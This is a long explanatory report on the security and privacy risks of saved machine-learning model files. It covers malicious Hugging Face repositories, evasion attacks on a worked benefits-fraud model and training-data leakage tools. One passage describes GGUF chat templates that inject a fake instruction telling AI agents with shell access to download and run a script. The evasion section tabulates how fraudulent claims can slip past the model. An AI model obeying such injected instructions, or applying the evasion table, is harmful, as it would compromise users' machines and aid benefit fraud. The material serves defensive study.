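The flaw was that Transformers copied every setting in the file into memory, including private ones that only the library was supposed to change. One of these settings determined which code the library used for part of the network. If an attacker set it to the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded and ran the Python package there. This happened with both safetensors and pickle weights, even if the user had left trust_remote_code off.

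The attack worked only if the victim had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security traced the flaw to version 4.56.0 of Transformers, released in August 2025, and the developers fixed it in version 5.3.0, released in March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but the remedy in either case is to upgrade. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads, which is a better guide to how many installations were at risk.

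Some attackers don't need a flaw in the library. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and included a script, loader.py. Running the script on Windows installed information-stealing malware. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but how many people ran the script is unknown. A scan of the weights alone would have missed the attack, which was in the script.

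### The malicious GGUF files of November 2026

In November 2026, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones containing GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times. Loading these files didn't run the attackers' code, so they aren't evidence that GGUF has the same weakness as pickle.

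Two of the five contained a Windows trojan after the end of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the trojan did nothing by itself. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it, but only if a user with the changed version chatted with the model, copied the command and ran it on a Windows computer.

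The other three repositories targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. If a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the chat template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had access to a command line, followed the instruction and didn't need a person's approval. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

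Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories. The download count had reached 2,807 by then, but it doesn't show how many people, if any, ran the command.

Switching to safetensors would have prevented only part of this. The Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, by 黃, cites an analyst at Spectrum Security who says that safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but that models in this format still depend on separate configuration files, which an attacker could tamper with to the same effect.

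### What converting the benefits model doesn't change

Suppose the benefits office saves its model in safetensors and changes the server to load only that format. An analyst who can upload models can no longer use one to run code on the server, unless the loading program has a flaw. The analyst can still upload a file with altered coefficients, which would load normally because it is a valid safetensors file.

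The new format also doesn't hide anything from someone who can read the file. The header is plain text, so a text editor will show that there are three coefficients and an intercept. One or two lines of Python will then print their values, 1.5, 0.8, −0.4 and −2.0. ONNX and skops files are just as readable, and a restricted loader or scanner leaves the original pickle unchanged.

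## What coefficients and structure give an attacker

Anyone who has the four numbers from the benefits model can work out by hand which claims the office will check. They can then choose or alter a claim so that it isn't checked, which security researchers call evasion. They also have a working copy of the model, which the office can't take back.

### Getting a claim past the example model

The office flags the claimant from the first example, who scored z = 0.7 with a new account, two past claims and one year at their address. If the claimant reports one past claim instead of two, z falls by 0.8 to −0.1, the probability drops to 0.475 and the claim passes. Adding two years at the address has the same effect, because 2 × 0.4 is also 0.8. Adding one year isn't enough, since z would still be 0.3.

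A dishonest claimant might guess that a longer stay at an address looks better, but without the file they wouldn't know how much longer it has to be. With it, they can pick the smallest lie that works, or the one the office is least likely to check. They can also rearrange the formula into a rule that covers every claim. A claim from a new account passes if the number of past claims is below 0.625 + 0.5 × (years at address). For an older account, the limit is 2.5 + 0.5 × (years at address).

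| Years at address | Most past claims that pass, new account | Most past claims that pass, older account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

People could use this table without knowing what a logistic regression is, and whoever drew it up could sell it to them.

### The shortest distance to the boundary

The points where z = 0 form the model's decision boundary. With three inputs the boundary is a flat surface, and the office flags the claims that lie on it or on one side of it. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface is at right angles to the surface, and in a linear model the coefficients give that direction. Written as a list, they are the weight vector w = (1.5, 0.8, −0.4), and its length is:

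‖w‖ = √(1.5² + 0.8² + 0.4²) = √3.05 ≈ 1.746

Moving a claim a distance d in the direction opposite to w lowers z by d × ‖w‖. To bring z down from 0.7 to 0, the attacker therefore needs:

d = |z| / ‖w‖ = 0.7 / 1.746 ≈ 0.40

Changing the claim by slightly more than this distance gets it through. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns). It describes an attack called DeepFool, which is based on this calculation and assumes the model is linear.

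The shortest route changes all three inputs at once. "New account" goes from 1 to 0.66, past claims from 2 to 1.82 and years at the address from 1 to 1.09. Nobody can submit such a claim, because an account is either new or not and the number of claims is a whole number, but the formula treats every input as a number that can take any value. It also counts a change of one in any input as the same distance, so the result depends on the units. If the office recorded time at the address in months, the same claim would be 0.41 from the boundary instead of 0.40.

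Dividing z by a single coefficient is more useful to a real attacker. For past claims, 0.7 / 0.8 is 0.875, which rounds up to one claim. For years at the address, 0.7 / 0.4 is 1.75, which rounds up to two years.

### Reading the split points of a tree

Many fraud and credit models are made of decision trees, which sort cases by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed number, called a split point. Suppose the office used a tree that flags a new account with more than 1.5 past claims, unless the person has lived at the address for more than 2.5 years. The saved file would contain both numbers, so the claimant could pass by reporting one past claim or three years at the address, but reporting two years would not help.

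Real models usually combine many trees in an ensemble. In a random forest, the trees vote. In a boosted ensemble, such as one built with the XGBoost library, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A falsified input that changes one tree's result may not change the overall answer, so the attacker can't simply read off which change to make. But *Treant* (2019), a paper on training trees to resist evasion, points out that the split points divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a single prediction. The attacker only has to find the nearest region that gives the answer they want.

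In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph wrote a tree ensemble as a set of equations and inequalities and gave them to a standard optimisation program, which found the closest input with a different prediction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles. If the program reports that the problem has no solution, no change to that input will produce a different prediction. An attacker can also weight each change, for example by making a false address count for more than an unreported claim.

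The search can be slow for a large ensemble. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a quicker alternative, Veritas, which searches a graph of the trees' leaves. Both methods need the complete structure of the trees, which a pickled ensemble contains.

### Following the gradient of a neural network

Anyone with a neural network's parameters can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the output. In the benefits model, the gradient of z consists of the three coefficients, so it is the same for every claim. A neural network has no single coefficient for each input, and its gradient depends on the input values.

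The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which He and colleagues write like this:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and J is a measure of the model's error. The attack moves every input by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. If the claimant in the example really is committing fraud, FGSM lowers the first two inputs and raises the third. Together these changes lower z by (1.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)ε = 2.7ε, so an ε of 0.26 is just enough.

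One big step along the gradient can fail to fool a neural network because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps from a random point near the original input. It recalculates the gradient at each step and, if the input has moved too far from the original, brings it back within the allowed distance.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used FGSM to attack a scikit-learn logistic regression that detects card fraud. Their data covered 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Before the attack, the model caught 92% of the frauds in the test data. With an ε of 2.2 it caught 56%, and raising ε further made no difference.

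A fraudster would find it hard to repeat this attack. Of the model's 30 inputs, 28 are statistical combinations of the original transaction details, which the data's publishers used to keep those details confidential. The attack changed each combination by 2.2, but a fraudster can't set these values directly. They would have to find a purchase whose details produce the right values, and there may not be one.

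### Attacks that carry over from another model

An attacker who doesn't have the office's exact model may have last year's file, one from a similar office, or a substitute they trained themselves. An attack on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer.

If the office retrains its model and gets an intercept of −1.9 and coefficients of 1.4, 0.75 and −0.35, the honest claim scores 0.65. It scores −0.10 with one fewer past claim and −0.05 with two extra years at the address. Both lies from the old file still work, but the margins are small, so a careful attacker would exaggerate a little more. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the general reason: models trained on similar data tend to divide up the possible inputs in similar ways.

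The two models don't have to be of the same kind. Fok and colleagues took the 36 altered frauds that had got past their logistic regression and tried them on a random forest, which missed 34. The forest was trained on the same data, which helped the attack. The published figures for the forest before the attack are inconsistent. They give its recall (the share of frauds caught) as 95%, but the table beside them shows no missed frauds, so 34 out of 36 may be a little too high.

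*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested whether attacks built on other models transfer to language models that classify network traffic. Attacks built on a logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those built on XGBoost 50.1%. A simple substitute model can therefore work as well as a complex one. The same may be true of attack methods. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, found that FGSM attacks transferred from a neural network to a random forest better than PGD attacks did, and attributes this to PGD fitting its changes too closely to the first model.

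Knowing where a model came from also helps an attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that an organisation may be easier to attack if it announces which open-source model it has adapted, because anyone can download the parent model and practise on it. Knowing whether a model is defended against evasion can help too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports tests of nine transfer attacks on 181 image models, some of which had such defences. On a standard set of small images, attacks built on undefended models lowered the accuracy of other undefended models by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks built on defended models did. Against defended models, attacks built on defended models did better, but by only 4.6 points.

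### How much the file adds

If transfer works so well, an attacker might not need the file. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), because they ran the same attack directly on each model and then tested the altered inputs on the others. One dataset consists of credit applications, and the attack had to respect rules about which applications were possible. The table shows the percentage of cases each model still classified correctly, so a low figure means a successful attack.

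| Model under attack | No attack | Attack built on this model | Best attack from another model | Worst attack from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 58.0% |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2% | 5.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 55.4% |

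The direct attack did best on the three neural networks. Attacks using a substitute ranged from almost useless to within nine percentage points of the direct attack, depending on the substitute. An outsider can't tell which substitute will work well without trying it on the real system, whereas someone with the file can test every attack in private first.

Having the file can't leave an attacker worse off, because someone with the file could use the transferred attack too. The random forest result seems to show otherwise, but Djilani and colleagues attacked the tree models with a search that uses their outputs and not their split points. The exact method from 2015 would make fuller use of the file, if it finished in a reasonable time, so the last two rows probably understate the danger of white-box access.

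In other studies, having the model file helps the attacker more. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked systems that detect intrusions on a car's internal network. Knowing the exact model helped far more than having its training data, which was not much better than knowing nothing. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compared attackers with full and partial knowledge of a regression model. Small attacks worked about equally well for both, but larger ones worked much better with full knowledge. The attacker with partial knowledge never succeeded when the goal was to change the model's whole range of predictions rather than just the average.

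Attackers without the file can also learn about the model by querying the live system, and enough queries can recover its coefficients. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack on a neural network may need only dozens of queries if the attacker sees the model's probabilities, but thousands if they see only its decisions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says decision-only attacks can take tens of thousands of queries, most of them very similar. Someone with the file can do all this work on their own computer and then send the real system one input.

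Small tabular models take far fewer queries. Suppose a claimant knows that the office flags their claim with one year at the address, and finds that it passes with nine. They then try five years and three, which both pass, and two, which doesn't. After four attempts they know that three years is the shortest stay that works. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses this halving method, among others, in an attack that sees only decisions, and reports success rates above 90% on models of several kinds. For such models, the file may mainly save the attacker queries and add little to their eventual chance of success. It may save more queries than the paper implies, because the attack starts by ranking the features by importance, which usually takes many predictions that the paper's formula for the number of queries leaves out.

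*GradEscape* (2025) found something similar for programs that detect AI-written text, where 2,000 queries gave an evasion rate close to the white-box one.

Black-box attacks vary a lot in effectiveness, though. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested eleven of them on models that judge whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Against the largest model, and with changes too faint to see, three attacks cut accuracy to about 50%, one cut it to about 95% and seven had no effect. When the researchers printed and scanned 20,000 altered images, the black-box attacks lost more of their power than white-box attacks do, so digital tests may overstate how well an outsider's attack would work on printed ballots.

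In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), a program learned by trial and error to hide network scans from an XGBoost detector. The paper's "black-box" and "white-box" labels refer to how many of the detector's input features the program could see. It never had the detector's parameters in either setting. The program succeeded 92.9% of the time in the black-box setting and 76.9% in the white-box one. The lower white-box rate shows that extra information can make learning harder, but it isn't evidence about whether having the model file helps an attacker.

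A high success rate can also mean that a model is fragile in general. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a calculated attack with random changes of the same size. On network traffic data, the calculated attack got past XGBoost 64.7% of the time, while the random changes did so 26.1% of the time. Most of the other studies lack this comparison, so some of the success they report may not depend on knowledge of the model.

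On balance, the file is most valuable to attackers who get few attempts. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) explain in *FRAUD-RLA* that card fraudsters can't practise, because every query is a real transaction and they can lose the card if one fails. Training a substitute model is also difficult because it takes labelled fraud data, which banks rarely share. With a stolen model file, fraudsters could practise offline and wouldn't need to train a substitute.

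### When the inputs are verified facts

The benefits office might reply that claimants can't lie to it. It has its own record of past claims, and it could check the account with the bank and the address with the council. If these checks are reliable, a claimant who has made two claims gains nothing from knowing that one claim would have been better.

The coefficients are still useful to a fraudster, who can wait until the account is no longer new or a claim is more than a year old. A gang with a list of stolen identities can run them all through its copy of the model and use only the ones that pass, without changing any of their details.

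An attacker also benefits from simply knowing that a claim will pass. Under the formula, the person in the first section with an older account and five years at their address could have up to four past claims before the office checked a new one. They could invent a dependent child or hide some income in each of those claims, because the model doesn't use either fact and nobody will check.

Lunghi and colleagues divide a card fraud model's inputs into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but can't change, such as card details, and those the fraudster can't see, such as the card's past transactions. Hidden inputs offer some protection even if the coefficients leak. Suppose a thief has stolen an identity with a new account and one year at the address, but doesn't know how many claims the victim has made. The thief can't calculate z, but can still work out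 that the claim will pass if the victim has made no more than one, which may be likely enough for the thief to try.

The office's argument does hold for some models. Djilani and colleagues also used a dataset on the survival of intensive-care patients. The attack cut XGBoost's accuracy on it from 80.4% to 35.7%, but a patient can't rewrite their own hospital measurements and has no reason to want a wrong prediction. Publishing that model's coefficients would create little risk of evasion, unless someone who enters the data stood to gain from the result.

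Disclosure is harmless in this respect if the people being scored can't influence the inputs, can't choose which case to submit and gain nothing from knowing the answer in advance. With a fraud model, good checks on the inputs can stop people from influencing them, but people will almost always gain from knowing the answer in advance, because the model is used to decide whom to investigate.

### The loss of the model itself

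Checking the inputs doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. A copy of the file gives the same answers as the original, and for the benefits model the copy could be just four numbers. An attacker doesn't need the same software to use the copy. Acharya and colleagues moved one of their own models from scikit-learn to PyTorch by extracting its coefficients, which is common practice with linear models.

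For a company that sells predictions, this can be a serious loss even if nobody evades the model. A lender may have spent years collecting records of which customers repaid their loans, and the coefficients sum up much of what it learned from them. A competitor with the file gets that knowledge without collecting the records. The National Cyber Security Centre describes models and other digital assets as a significant investment and an attractive target for theft. Without the file, a competitor could try model extraction, which means rebuilding the model from its answers to queries, but that takes time and the copy may be inexact.

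A stolen model loses value over time because the thief usually doesn't get the training data or the code that prepares the inputs, and so can't easily update the model as customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. The owner can speed up this loss by retraining their own model. But changing a password won't recover a file that someone has already copied, and the old copy can still help an attacker because attacks that work on it can also work on the new model.

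## Training data held in or recoverable from the file

A leaked model file can also harm the people whose records were used to train the model. Some files contain those records, either because the model needs them to make predictions or because the software library kept a copy that the model never uses. Even a file without any records can reveal something about individuals, because training fitted the parameters to their data.

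### Models that need their training records

A k-nearest neighbours model classifies a new case by majority vote among the k most similar training cases. If the benefits office used such a model with k set to 5, its server would flag a new claim when at least three of the five most similar old claims were fraudulent. The file would have to contain every old claim and whether it was fraudulent.

A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups of cases. It keeps the training cases nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, and usually compares each new case with them. This makes it an instance-based model. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises that trusted research environments should not generally release such models, because anyone with the file can read the records. The recommendations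 came out of GRAIMATTER, a British project on how these environments could let researchers take trained models away.

One of the project's examples is a support vector machine that predicts whether hospital patients will survive. The researchers want to give it to hospitals, but staff at the research environment check the file and find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records. When the staff ask them to remove the records, the researchers explain that the model won't work without them. The conversation is invented, but the project trained the model on real hospital data, which its owners had anonymised and published.

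The staff suggest using a different kind of model, using a differentially private version of this one, or keeping the model on a secure server and letting hospitals send it queries. Differential privacy adds randomness during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

If a support vector machine has a linear boundary, its owner can avoid the problem more easily by adding the support vectors together into one coefficient per input and then discarding them. Scikit-learn's general-purpose SVC class keeps the vectors even when the boundary is linear, but its LinearSVC class doesn't store any.

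Leaving names out of the training table gives limited protection, because someone may still recognise a person from the other columns. Suppose one of the old claims came from someone with a new account, six past claims and 31 years at the same address. An acquaintance who knew these facts could find the matching row in the nearest-neighbour file and see whether the claim was fraudulent.

### Copies that the library keeps

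A linear or logistic regression needs only its coefficients and intercept to make predictions, but some libraries save the training data with them. DARE UK gives the example of the glm() function in the statistics language R, which keeps the data by default so that others can reproduce the analysis. This function fits logistic regressions, so the benefits model would contain every claim it was trained on if the office used glm() and kept the defaults, but none if it used scikit-learn.

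The same is true of ordinary linear regression, where the default depends on the library. Statsmodels, in the second row, is a Python library for statistical analysis.

| Software | Training records in the saved model by default | How to leave them out |
|---|---|---|
| R's lm() | All the variables in the regression, row by row | Set model = FALSE, but see below |
| Statsmodels' OLS results | The full input and outcome arrays | Set remove_data=True when saving |
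| Scikit-learn's LinearRegression | None | Nothing to do |

In R, setting model = FALSE removes the copy of the training table, but the saved object still contains a fitted value and a residual for each record, which add up to the original outcome. It also contains the QR decomposition of the input matrix, from which one line of R can rebuild the inputs. Copying only the coefficients into a new file is safer.

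Ritchie and colleagues print the saved regression from the first section in both binary and readable form. A person checking the binary form by eye could not spot the four training observations in it.

A simple check is to look at the file's size. DARE UK recommends that staff ask questions if a model is about as big as its training data, because the model should normally be far smaller. A pickle of the benefits model takes up about a kilobyte, and 10,000 old claims with four numbers each would add another 320 kilobytes. The check catches a library that keeps the whole table, but not a file with only a few records in it. It also works poorly for large neural networks, which can have more parameters than there were training records.

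### Tree leaves with one person in them

Each route through a decision tree ends at a leaf, which gives the prediction. By default, scikit-learn allows a leaf based on a single training record. The office's tree might have a leaf for new accounts with more than five past claims and more than 30 years at the address, and the neighbour's claim from the earlier example could be the only training record there.

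The saved decision tree shows how many training records reached each leaf and how many of them were fraudulent. Someone with the file could find a leaf reached by a single fraudulent record and work out whose it was from the branches leading there. An outsider sending queries would see only that the model predicts fraud with full confidence for such claims, not whether the prediction is based on one training record or a hundred.

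Staff can check a single tree by hand for leaves that make a person stand out, but this is slow. They may not be able to do it for a random forest. DARE UK points out that each tree gives a partial view of the data, and a person may stand out only where leaves from several trees overlap. The project's example rules for trees and forests require at least five training records per leaf.

### Membership inference

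Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing else. For the benefits model, it would show that someone had claimed benefits. In another of DARE UK's illustrations, the model predicts how well cancer patients will respond to a drug. Everyone in the training data had cancer, so anyone who discovers that a well-known politician's record was included also learns that the politician had cancer.

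The attacker already knows the politician's age and some of his other health problems, and proceeds like this:

1. Make up records for fictional patients, similar to those in the published description of the study.
2. Train a model of the same kind on some of these records. Researchers call this a shadow model.
3. Note how confident the shadow model is about the records used to train it, and how confident it is about the others.
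4. Train a second model, the attack model, to tell the two groups apart by these confidence levels.
5. Enter the politician's details into the real model and pass its confidence to the attack model, which estimates whether he was in the training data.

This works because models are often more confident about cases they were trained on. The difference is greatest when a model has overfitted, meaning it has memorised details of its training data that don't help with new cases. The benefits model has only four parameters and was trained on thousands of records, so it can't memorise much, and this attack would probably do little better than guessing.

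An attacker can sometimes identify people in the training data without a shadow model. In an example from DARE UK, a recruitment agency obtains a model that predicts insolvency among drug users. The agency knows a few people who took part in the study, and notices that the model gives them probabilities near 25% or 75%, while other people get about 50%. It then stops interviewing applicants who score near 25% or 75%. The project generated the data for this example, and a real model would rarely separate the two groups this clearly.

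### What the file adds to membership inference

The attack above needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could carry it out through a website. An attacker with the file can also use the model's internal values. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes a white-box attack that combines the model's predictions and error with the outputs of a neural network's inner layers and the gradient for each record, which shows how the parameters would have to change to fit the record better. The gradient tends to be small for a training record because training has already adjusted the parameters to fit it. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), Leino and Fredrikson showed in 2020 that the gradient's size alone is a strong sign of whether a record was in the training data.

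For a logistic regression, though, having the file doesn't help with this. The gradient for one record is:

(p − y) × (1, x₁, x₂, x₃)

Here p is the model's probability, y is the true answer (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise) and the x values are the inputs, with the 1 standing for the intercept. For the claimant in the first section, who has a new account, two past claims and one year at the address, p is 0.67. If the claim was fraudulent, the gradient is −0.33 × (1, 1, 2, 1). An outsider who knows the claimant's details and sees the probability can calculate the same gradient. For the inner layers of a neural network, the gradient also depends on the weights, which an outsider doesn't have.

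Recent papers differ on how much white-box access matters in general. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) considers black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the best strategy depends mainly on the model's error on the record. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes white-box attacks as typically getting stronger signals, and *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes them as generally an upper bound on what a model leaks. These are remarks about the field, not measurements. They can all be true, since the upper bound may be only slightly higher than what a black-box attack can achieve.

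As with evasion, someone with the file can run any black-box attack on their own copy, and they see every probability in full. The argument that black-box attacks are nearly as good as white-box ones assumes that an outsider can calculate the model's error, which requires a probability. If the benefits office's server replied only "check" or "pass", an outsider couldn't calculate the error, so the file would be more useful to an attacker.

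### Model inversion

Model inversion means using a model to reconstruct features of its training data. In the most common version, often called attribute inference, an attacker who knows other details about a person uses the model to infer a missing one.

DARE UK demonstrates this with a model that predicts cancer risk, trained on 200 made-up patients. The attacker knows that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but not his weight category or blood pressure. The attacker tries all 20 combinations of the four weight categories and five blood pressure categories, and compares the model's confidence for each. One combination gets 93.8% and the next highest gets 57.7%, so the attacker correctly concludes that the politician is overweight with slightly high blood pressure. The project suggests that a much larger training set and different settings could have prevented this.

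Ritchie and colleagues describe a more ambitious version that does need the parameters. The attacker makes up a rough dataset, trains a model on it, and keeps adjusting the data until the model's parameters match the stolen ones. This wouldn't recover the benefits office's old claims, because a vast number of datasets would produce the same four parameters. A network with more parameters than training records gives the attacker far more values to match, so fewer datasets would fit.

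White-box access also saves work. With a neural network, the attacker can use gradients to see how to improve a guess instead of trying values one by one. With the benefits model, they can rearrange the formula. Suppose an attacker sees that a claimant scored z = 0.7, and knows that the account is new and that the person has lived at the address for a year. The number of past claims is then:

(0.7 + 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 2

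This is a privacy problem for the claimant, but it isn't a leak of training data, because the calculation works equally well for someone who claimed for the first time last week. DARE UK distinguishes the two by comparing an attack's success on training records with its success on other records. If the attack guesses a missing fact correctly for 30% of both groups, the model has only learned a general pattern. If it succeeds for 60% of training records and 30% of other records, the model contains something specific to the people in the training data.

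### The GRAIMATTER experiments

The project ran 1,066,950 membership inference experiments on public health datasets in table form. It attacked AdaBoost, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, XGBoost and support vector machines, including a differentially private version. For each type, it tried between 12 and 3,840 combinations of settings. The researchers split each dataset into three equal parts, for training the model, training the shadow model and testing, and repeated the split five times.

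They compared four scenarios, three of which follow attacks published earlier by Salem. The attack model was a random forest in all of them.

| Scenario | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The real model's probabilities for records known to be in or out of its training data |
| Salem 1 | A shadow model trained on other records from the same dataset |
| Salem-synth | A shadow model trained on artificial records that imitate the dataset |
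| Salem 2 | A shadow model trained on unrelated breast cancer data |

The worst-case attack is meant to find weaknesses that a cleverer attack might exploit in future. It isn't realistic, since someone who already has the training data has no need to attack the model. DARE UK calls it a white-box scenario, but it uses only the model's probabilities, not its parameters, so its results don't show what an attacker gains by reading the file.

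The worst case gave the highest average risk estimates and flagged many models that looked safe under Salem 1. The researchers counted only models that made good predictions, so the flagged models weren't just badly trained. Older methods such as decision trees and support vector machines could also be vulnerable.

The researchers found that settings that were safe on one dataset could be very unsafe on another. They measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a training record a higher score than a record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With many random forest settings, the attack's AUC was 0.5 on one dataset and 1 on another, so the project recommends testing each model before release, even if its settings were safe on other data.

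A random forest's settings can still help predict whether it will be vulnerable. The researchers trained a model to make this prediction using results from one hospital dataset, and it identified 87% of the vulnerable forests in a second dataset. A facility could use a tool like this to warn researchers early, but at that rate it would miss about one in eight vulnerable forests.

### Testing a model before release

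*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free tool that members of the same group built from their methods. The tool has one set of functions for use during training and another for attacking the finished model.

Researchers train models using modified versions of scikit-learn classes that warn them about risky settings, such as allowing a tree leaf with one record. Each facility can set its own limits in a rules file. Researchers can ignore a warning, but it will appear in the report to the facility's staff. The version from the original project will not train nearest-neighbour models.

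Once the model is finished, SACRO-ML runs the worst-case attack and a more realistic one called LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. LiRA trains many shadow models, some with a given record and some without it, and tests which group the real model's confidence on that record resembles more. The tool also runs an attribute inference attack. For each attribute, it divides the share of training records for which the attack guesses the value correctly by the same share for other records. A ratio above 1 for any attribute suggests a leak.

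A model's average results aren't enough to judge its privacy risk. DARE UK describes a hypothetical attack on 100 training records and 100 others that identifies ten training records and ten outsiders with certainty, and guesses at random for the remaining 180. Its AUC, the average measure, would be 0.595. Random guessing would produce anything from 0.38 to 0.62 on a test of this size, so the average wouldn't show that ten people had lost their privacy. The project therefore also looks at the records with the highest and lowest scores.

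According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, SACRO-ML has since added PyTorch support and "structural attacks", which look for signs of risk in the model's structure. The developers have removed the modified TensorFlow classes, which trained neural networks with differential privacy. AI-SDC's *SACRO-ML* (2026) records further measures for the structural attacks in January. Version 2.0.1, which PyPI's *SACRO-ML* dates to September 2026, also has a membership attack that uses quantile regression. The structural attacks are quick, so staff can run them first and find some problems before spending time on shadow models.

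At least one facility, HIC in Dundee, routinely runs such tests. According to its *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*, experts there attack every model with full access to its parameters, then decide whether to release it based on the worst-case results.

SACRO-ML can show that a model is vulnerable, but a good result doesn't prove that it is safe. Someone may invent a better attack later, and the facility can't recall a file it has already released. The worst-case test partly allows for better attacks by giving the attack more information than a real attacker would have. It still works from the model's outputs, so it could miss records that the file contains but the model doesn't use, such as those in the copy kept by R, and staff need to look for these separately.

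The latest guidance, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a framework of 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release. Each specifies who is responsible and whether they must, should or could follow it. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so staff can spend less time on low-risk models.

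A related poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by what they produce instead of how they were trained. For instance-based models, it suggests either anonymising the training data and removing stored records where possible, or letting only trusted users query the model. For other groups, it recommends simulated attacks.

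### Records hidden on purpose

The tests above assume that the researcher is honest. An insider who wants to take confidential records out of a secure facility could hide them in a model file and ask for permission to release it. The insider could encode the records as small changes to some of the model's millions of parameters, much as people can hide text in a digital photograph. A pickle makes hiding records easier, because the insider can store them as a separate object alongside the model.

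Ritchie and colleagues think this risk is low for traditional statistics, because a table or chart has little room for hidden data and staff can read it. They found no evidence of researchers at these facilities misusing outputs in this way. But they consider the threat more serious for machine learning, because the files are large and unreadable, and because a complete medical image or genome may be worth stealing. Demonstrations have shown that data can be hidden in models, and they know of no clear way for a facility's manager to detect it.

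SACRO-ML offers a partial check by saving a copy of the model straight after training and comparing it with the version the researcher wants to release. In one of DARE UK's examples, a researcher trains a random forest with unsafe settings and then edits them to look safe. The tool's report lists both altered settings and recommends refusing the release. The comparison would also reveal a change to the trees, but not records that the researcher had worked into the training process beforehand.

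Staff have to read the training code for that. DARE UK recommends that researchers hand over all of it, including the data preparation steps, and that facilities accept only file types that staff can open and inspect. It also recommends keeping the code and data so that someone can repeat the training later. A facility could go further by retraining the model itself and releasing its own copy. If the training is exactly repeatable, any difference between the two copies would need an explanation.

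The project team also considered hiding the vulnerable parts of a model, such as support vectors, from researchers and from anyone who later obtains the file, but abandoned the idea as impractical.

### What counts as disclosure

Experts disagree about when a model reveals too much. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack succeeds and how often it gives a false alarm, while statisticians and the people who run research environments tend to think that nobody should be able to believe they have identified someone, whether or not they are right.

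The difference matters because a successful-looking attack can be wrong most of the time. DARE UK gives a formula for the chance that a person really was in the training data when the attack says so:

P = (A × TPR) / (A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR)

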